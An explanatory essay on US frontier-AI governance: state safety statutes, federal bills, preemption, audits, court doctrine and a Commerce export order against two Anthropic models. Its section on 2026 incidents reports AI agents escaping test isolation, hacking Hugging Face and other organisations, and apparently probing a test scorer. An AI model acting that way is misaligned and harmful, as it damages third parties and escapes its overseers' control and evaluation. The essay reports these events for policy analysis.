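# Whether regulators and courts should act on frontier AI before legislators or the industry agree

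## What it means for a regulator or court to act first

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. In the United States, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to very little law written for such models. A few states have passed safety statutes, but Congress has not. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement in Congress as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. In early December, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI still found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, could not yet tell what form the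 effort on AI would take.

Other parts of government have acted in the meantime. On June 12 the federal government issued an export directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Both steps relied on laws written for other purposes. Should agencies and courts take such steps, or wait until legislators have passed safety requirements or developers have settled on a common practice?

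### The incidents of 2026

Much of the pressure to act comes from a handful of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, got into outside computer systems without permission. The largest began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which the company ran with certain safeguards off in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. By OpenAI's own account, an alert on June 27 led its staff to unexpected agent activity, and they advised that the tests need not stop. From July 8 agents reached the public internet, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*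 (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find clues to how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nearly all of this information comes from the developers. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI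 could redact non-public information, and the team's remit did not include checking OpenAI's separate report.

### What a legislature, an agency and a court can do

A legislature has the widest reach of the three. Congress, or a state legislature within its own state, can create a new duty, set the penalty for breaking it, and create and fund an agency to enforce it. Legislators start the process themselves, and the statute binds everyone who fits its description, including companies founded after it passes. But passing a statute requires broad agreement. A federal bill needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators just to end debate.

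An agency, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission, has only the powers that a statute gave it, but within those powers it can act on its own initiative. It can issue a rule, which applies to a whole class of firms much as a statute does, or an order, which applies to the company it names. To make a rule, an American agency usually publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues the final text, which can take years, but there are quicker routes. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an "interim final rule". It takes effect on the day it is published, and the public then has 60 days to comment.

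A court can act only when a plaintiff brings a legal claim against a particular defendant. The plaintiff may be an injured person, another company or a state's attorney general. A plaintiff who wins may get money or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can also grant a temporary injunction before trial. The judgment binds the parties and affects other developers indirectly, because an appeal court's reasoning governs later cases in the same jurisdiction and because those developers' lawyers and insurers will expect similar suits.

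That narrowness is a weakness. If a court held one developer back, its competitors could carry on, and the public might end up no safer. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson making a similar point about Florida and asking for policies for "the entire AI industry—not just one company". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but any company in its position could fairly make the same complaint.

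These decisions are not necessarily final. A company can challenge an agency's rule or order in court, and a legislature can usually undo an agency's or court's decision by passing a statute, if it has the votes.

### Acting first, following and waiting

An agency or court acts first when it imposes a binding requirement before the legislature has enacted it or the industry has adopted it. It is following when someone else has already settled the requirement. An agency that writes the detailed rules a statute requires is following, and so is a court that holds one developer to a precaution its competitors already take. An agency or court waits when it could impose a requirement but doesn't, so an agency with no power over the matter is not waiting.

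The November chip rule is a fairly clear example of a regulator acting first. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, as opposed to shipping the chips. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate that activity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bill was still a proposal when the bureau issued the rule.

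Most cases are less clear, because the regulator or court is using a law that a legislature enacted. Florida's suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices, which the state banned decades ago. A supporter of the suit can therefore say that the attorney general is following the legislature. A critic can reply that a ban on deception is very different from an order about outside safety checks on AI models. The critic has the stronger argument about the definition, because an agency or court acts first when it imposes a specific requirement that no statute contains and developers have not adopted, even if it uses an old power to do so. Acting first in this sense can still be entirely lawful.

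Waiting also means something different for an agency than for a court. An agency can put off acting for years without explaining why. A judge with a properly filed case has to rule eventually, and refusing an injunction is a decision in the defendant's favor. Meanwhile, developers go on building and releasing models under rules they largely set for themselves. The campaign group Irreplaceable would have the developers wait instead. Its director told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, that a halt to frontier development would give Congress time to write good legislation.

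Waiting for consensus can mean waiting for legislators or the industry to agree. Waiting for legislators means waiting until they vote, and sometimes until well after. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

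A regulator or court that waits for the industry to agree is waiting for the leading developers to adopt a practice, so the companies whose conduct is at issue control how long it waits. They can be slow for innocent reasons as well as self-interested ones. For example, an auditor has little to audit against without a standard for companies' internal controls, and companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House stressed the importance of developing such standards at a meeting in December, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

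Waiting for scientific evidence means waiting for someone to answer a factual question, which a vote or agreement cannot do. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest of the models involved kept attacking after its recorded reasoning showed that it had recognised a real company's system, while the newest stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. Anthropic noted that this fits the hopeful idea that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison and that it would need more testing to be confident. A regulator could reasonably want to see the results of that testing. The evidence may also get harder to collect. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

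These distinctions matter because a good reason for one kind of waiting often does not justify another. The argument for deferring to elected legislators is about who should decide, so it would hold even if the science were settled. Doubt about whether a safety measure works is a reason not to require it, and applies equally to a statute and a court order.

### One requirement in five legal forms

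Suppose an outside auditor had to test every frontier model before its developer released it. The force of this requirement would depend heavily on who adopted it.

| Form | What the text would require | Who starts it | Who must comply | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer above a stated size must obtain an outside audit before release | Legislators | All developers that meet the definition | Penalties that the statute sets |
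| Agency rule | The same duty, with detailed test methods, under a power in an older statute | The agency | The class of firms that the older statute covers | Fines or other sanctions available under the older statute |
| Company-specific order | Company X may not release Model Y until an auditor has reported | The agency | Company X | The same sanctions, against Company X alone |
| Court judgment | Company X must have Model Y audited, as a remedy for a legal wrong | A plaintiff | Company X | Contempt of court |
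| Voluntary standard | Developers that sign up will hire an auditor | The companies, sometimes with government encouragement | Nobody, strictly speaking | Embarrassment, and perhaps awkward evidence in a later lawsuit |

State legislators have already tried to require outside evaluation, and CSIS traced the mixed results. New York's RAISE Act included the requirement at first, but the signed text left it out after fierce opposition. California legislators added it to their bill in July 2025 and later removed it, so developers there need only disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept it. Tam, in *United States*, dates the Illinois duty to 2028 and describes it as an annual audit of compliance, which is less than a test of each model before release. This history doesn't show whether audits work. But once the Illinois duty applies, a regulator or court that ordered outside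 evaluation there would be following the legislature, to the extent that the statute requires what was ordered. The same order would be acting first in a state whose legislature had dropped the requirement.

Florida's request comes close to asking a court to act first. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that, on Bloomberg Law's reading, the motion would make OpenAI obtain authorisation before releasing new models, with a third-party safety review. The motion cites the Hugging Face breach in support. A judge who granted it would be setting up something much like a licensing system for one company.

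Voluntary versions of such a requirement already exist. Signers of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A signer that missed the date would probably break no law, though a consumer-protection agency might treat the broken public promise as deception. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are closer to the hypothetical requirement, but the federal framework for such access is also voluntary.

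The five forms also differ in how easy they are to undo. Repealing a statute takes another statute. An official can withdraw a company-specific order as quickly as a predecessor issued it, which makes mistakes easier to correct but could also let a company with political influence get an order lifted.

### Three grounds of dispute

People who disagree about acting first mostly disagree about legitimacy, expertise or speed. Legitimacy concerns whether an agency head or a single judge has the right to settle a question that elected legislators have argued over and left open. Expertise concerns who knows enough to write a requirement that does more good than harm, when the people who know the most about frontier models tend to work for the companies selling them. Speed concerns what happens while everyone deliberates. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal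 that would stop states from applying certain AI laws of their own for three years, telling a Washington panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His point also counts against hasty regulation, since a rule that an agency writes today may fit little of what developers are building three years from now.

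## How much legislators and AI companies agree on

People can agree that frontier models pose a serious problem without agreeing on whether government should act, what companies should have to do, or who should enforce it. Lawmakers have to settle all four points before they can pass a statute. On December 1, 2026, a Republican state legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate debated AI law at a Washington conference, and all three wanted more oversight, Keith reported. They disagreed about how much of it should be federal and whether a national law should override state laws, and Congress is in much the same position.

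### What voters want

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier that year in which 65% of Americans thought government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

The November elections are harder to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI drove the votes of just 1%, the lowest share for any option he offered.

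Both results could be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still name something else when asked what mattered most. The exit poll is also weak evidence of demand for safety rules in particular. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the question as one about data centres, and someone who objects to a data centre nearby may be thinking mostly about electricity bills. Buchanan's respondents did put AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said in the same Newsweek webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that events were slipping out of their control. That gives legislators a reason to act but very little guidance about what to require.

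### What the statutes and bills have in common

Legislators have been more specific than voters about what they want. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

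Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have put forward two federal proposals that build on those statutes. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and, for the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

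| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | As in California | Yes, to a new Commerce Department official |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes, to check compliance | Yes, a federally licensed one, to check compliance and judge the safeguards | Yes, with a stricter assessment for the largest developers |
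| Largest ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The five texts match on publishing and reporting partly because of copying. Some of the June draft's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, and the New York and Illinois provisions are substantially the same. This makes the match slightly weaker evidence of agreement than five independently written texts would be. Still, majorities in three state legislatures went beyond sharing a concern and voted for these duties.

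The duties they agreed on are fairly light, though. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers the required topics but reveals almost nothing. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand a better one. The states have agreed much less on how good developers' safeguards must be than on the duty to publish them.

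They also define similar terms differently. The three state statutes count some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents, while the June draft left deception out. The FRONTIER Act includes deception, except where a test was designed to provoke it. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which apparently prompted the bill. That breach began during a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, so the bill might not cover it.

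### Two meanings of an audit

Audits are the clearest example of people using one word for different things. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework is any good. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire an auditor each year to check compliance. Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

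The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "adequate" as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Weighing that risk against a model's benefits is much harder than checking whether a company kept its promises, and two competent assessors could easily reach different answers.

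People who support audits also disagree about who should control the auditors. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding, and the Illinois statute gives no agency explicit power to write rules to prevent this. Both federal texts would have the Commerce Department license the assessors and revoke the licences of bad ones. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act but found a gap in it. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company with nothing to sell yet could spend well over $10 billion and avoid the stricter assessment.

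### Why agreement on duties has not produced a federal law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, divides legislators far more than the safety duties do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The narrower June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

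That phrase may be broader than it looks, because Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a federal statute displaced California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way the statute barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, the June draft could have displaced a child-safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

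The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year freeze.

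The sponsors responded by narrowing the clause. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI systems. This won over some critics. Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

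Even the narrower clause would require a major concession by the states, which would lose power over the duties they had agreed on. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about how much of them would survive.

The election then allowed Democrats to hope for more. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a reworked bill that would set a federal floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte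 had presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, which a federal floor would allow.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that Trahan had not released the full text as of November 29. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which also includes a floor. With a floor, someone would have to decide whether a particular state law is more protective than the federal one. That isn't obvious if, say, a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits.

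Democrats still cannot legislate alone, because in the Senate they are four votes short of ending debate on most bills and eleven short of overriding a veto. A bill written without Obernolte may therefore suit more Democrats but be less likely to become law.

Republicans are not united either. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator on the December panel, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Other members of Congress want different measures. Crowell & Moring's list includes a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would let people hacked by AI agents sue, and one by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Several bills, including the FRONTIER Act,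 would also give a federal department emergency power to halt a model.

### What the companies have accepted

OpenAI has gone somewhat beyond general calls for regulation. On June 2 it published a blueprint that would turn the core of the three state statutes into federal law and then displace the states, which it calls "reverse federalism". The blueprint would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. But the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one anyway if the centre missed its deadline, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

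Two leading developers accept compulsory government testing but disagree about what should happen after a model fails. This disagreement is large because, without the power to block a release, testing mainly informs people, which is useful but may not stop a company from launching a valuable product.

Khan also pointed out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that Congress could displace the state laws years before the centre develops one. In the meantime, developers would face fewer enforceable duties than they do now. OpenAI may sincerely want both halves of its blueprint, but the relief from state regulation would come much sooner.

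In September the debate turned to the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and employees made their own appeal in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns,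 according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The executives endorsed much more than they committed their companies to. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new commitments concern evaluators and don't limit how fast either company may go. Anthropic had loosened its own limit in February by dropping a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei's call for coordination is consistent with that change, since a company that stops alone may lose ground. Regulators can therefore infer little from his support for a slower industry about what Anthropic would accept on its own.

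The White House accord of September 29 has more signers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to hire an outside auditor, set up internal controls and make a board committee responsible for oversight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that no court can enforce the accord. The accord is decent evidence that these companies would tolerate outside auditors, but it gives little reason to think they would let a government choose what the auditors examine or fine a company that ignored them.

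### Two hard cases

A company that regularly asks for regulation but opposes every bill agrees that government should act, but not on any specific requirement. An agency could not fairly cite that company's speeches as consent to a particular order. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, comes fairly close to this position. Its president, Matt Schruers, wants a consistent national standard, and in May the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad state AI bill.

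Its objections may still be sincere. Bullock opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, then praised the bill once the sponsors had narrowed that clause. His example suggests that a reasonable test for a company is whether it supports the bill once legislators fix the problem it complained about. If it finds a new objection each time, its general support for regulation means little. OpenAI has at least named statutes it would accept in federal form, but only as part of a bargain that ends the states' role.

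In the opposite case, every leading developer follows a practice, but none would accept a law requiring it. This counts as industry consensus, although the developers haven't agreed to face penalties if they stop. They may fear that legislators would lock in a method that will soon be out of date, which is a good reason to write the law flexibly. Or they may want to be free to skip the practice when it gets expensive, in which case voluntary adoption is likely to fail when it would be most useful.

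Five developers voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, would accept a legal requirement to do so. If an agency turned these voluntary agreements into a binding rule, the companies would do little differently from today. But the agency would have to decide for itself who enforces the rule and what happens to a model that fails, and there is no agreement on either question.

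The table below runs from the most agreement to the least.

| Requirement | Legislators | Developers | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Law in three states and part of both federal texts | OpenAI supports a federal version; xAI's framework is minimal | How much detail a framework needs and who judges its quality |
| Report serious incidents | Law in three states and part of both federal texts | OpenAI would put the core of the state laws into federal law | What counts as an incident, and whether companies get 72 hours or 15 days |
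| Hire an outside auditor to check compliance | Law in Illinois and part of both federal texts | Six companies promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord | Who licenses auditors and sets their task |
| Let government test models before release | No federal requirement yet | Five developers cooperate voluntarily; OpenAI and Anthropic propose a requirement | Whether a failed test should block release |
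| Have an outside assessor judge whether safeguards are adequate | Part of both federal texts, but of none of the three state statutes | No common position | How to weigh a model's benefits against catastrophic risk |
| Replace state safety laws with one national standard | Obernolte wants uniformity; Trahan and Lieu would keep stricter state laws | OpenAI supports it | Whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling |
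| Slow or pause frontier development | A few bills | Amodei and Altman support a slower pace in principle; Zuckerberg doubts the need | Nearly everything, including who would decide and how to stop competitors from racing ahead |

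## Legal authority to act without a new statute

While Congress argues over preemption, American agencies keep the powers that earlier Congresses gave them. An agency that wants to regulate a new technology argues that the technology falls under a broad term in an old statute, such as "air pollutant" or "deceptive". If someone sues over the rule or order, a court decides whether the agency read the statute correctly. The Supreme Court has become much less willing to accept such readings since 2007, although it has not ruled them out.

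### How the Supreme Court reads old statutes

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the decision most favourable to new uses of old statutes, though the agency involved didn't want the power. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that it judges may endanger public health or welfare. Campaigners petitioned the agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It refused, saying that the statute gave it no such power and that using the power would be unwise anyway, because the government already had voluntary programmes and was negotiating with other countries. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It held that the statute defines an air pollutant broadly enough to include carbon dioxide, whether or not the legislators who wrote it had climate change in mind. It also held that the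 agency could refuse to act only for reasons connected to whether the gases endanger public health or welfare.

The ruling helps an agency that wants to act first, because the agency doesn't have to show that Congress foresaw the technology. It also means that when a statute requires an agency to act once it finds a danger, the agency can't use ongoing debate in Congress as a reason not to investigate. But few of the powers that officials have used on frontier AI come with such a duty.

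In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), by contrast, the Court held, six to three, that the EPA had exceeded its authority under the same act. In 2015 the agency had used a seldom-used section to set limits for power stations that assumed a shift of generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance to point to "clear congressional authorization". It had developed the doctrine in earlier cases, including one that struck down the FDA's tobacco rule. The justices were suspicious partly because the EPA had claimed a sweeping new power under an old statute, and partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

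When an agency acts because Congress is stuck, the failed bills that make its action seem necessary are also evidence that it lacks the power to act. If the Federal Trade Commission announced a licensing system for frontier models under its general power over unfair practices, the developers' lawyers would presumably start by citing the AI bills that never passed. Penalising one company for one false safety claim would be much safer legally, because the commission has penalised companies for false claims for decades.

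In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one that it adopted early and has held consistently. An agency acting first is usually announcing a new view, which deserves the least weight.

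None of these cases involved national security, where the government has gone furthest on AI. *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, came closer. Six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on that point. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by two others, argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

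The Court therefore has no majority on whether the doctrine applies to security and foreign-trade powers. The case is also only loosely comparable to an export order. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, whereas presidents have restricted exports under delegated powers for generations. Still, the government can no longer assume that an emergency will persuade the justices to read a trade statute broadly.

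### Gridlock as an argument for agencies

In *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), Jody Freeman and David Spence drew nearly the opposite lesson from a deadlocked Congress. They studied how the EPA applied the Clean Air Act to climate change and how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission applied a 1935 statute to modern electricity markets. They argued that a polarised Congress rarely updates its statutes, so either agencies or courts will end up adapting them. Agencies know the subject better, answer to the president and to the congressional committees that fund them, and can expect a lawsuit if they overreach. Freeman and Spence concluded that courts have more reason to defer to agencies when Congress is largely absent.

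A critic can reply that legislators sometimes leave a law alone because they don't want to change it, and that an agency that fills every gap makes it easier for Congress to do nothing. The Supreme Court has since sided with the critics on deference to agencies, but Freeman and Spence's practical point still holds, because someone has to decide how a 1935 or 2018 statute applies to a problem its drafters never considered.

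Their case for trusting agencies depends on the checks they described. Both agencies they discussed worked largely through public proceedings, where companies could object before a rule took effect. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic had almost none of those checks.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

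On June 12 Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, and the department need not publish the letter or invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

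Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets officials require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk as his reason for acting.

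The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a cloud service typically has a customer's email address and internet address, and that anyone can disguise their internet address with a virtual private network. Blocking access from abroad would not have been enough either. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

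Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's sales software or coding tools might automatically send requests to Fable 5 on behalf of a foreign employee. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees as well as its customers. The rule was written for shipments of machines or transfers of blueprints, where the exporter usually knows the recipient. When officials applied it to a chatbot, the effect was close to a recall.

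### Does using a model count as exporting it?

When someone in Canada types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on a server and only the answer is sent back. The order was lawful only if export law covers that exchange. The government might claim to control the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its answers, or access to it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

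The government's more ambitious argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helps someone build such a tool arguably meets this definition, and Anthropic plainly releases it to the user. Rozenshtein thought this reading plausible. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter restricted the models as a whole, without specifying which controlled items their answers might help produce.

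That leaves access, which is what the letter restricted. Officials could argue that access gives away part of the model through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The government's case also rests on more than an appeal to security. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always reached intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The 2018 statute lists telling a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control. A ban limited to China and Russia might have achieved little if their intelligence services could open accounts elsewhere.

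The critics can point to the Bureau of Industry and Security's own past positions. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, so long as the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found that the opinions were still on the bureau's website after the order. In a 2016 rule, the bureau also said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the provision on foreign nationals inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. Harvard Law Review saw no good reason to treat distillation, which is also laborious, more strictly.

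The critics can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had supported and the House passed in January 2026. Neither the House nor the bureau would have had much reason to back the bill if the department already had power over remote access. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in named countries, although the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

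On the text alone, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users. Their argument is much stronger under *Loper Bright*, because the bureau had consistently said the opposite of its current position for years. The major questions doctrine might also help them, because the order claimed a new power over a product with hundreds of millions of users, in an area where Congress was considering a bill. But the order applied to two models from one company, and three justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all.

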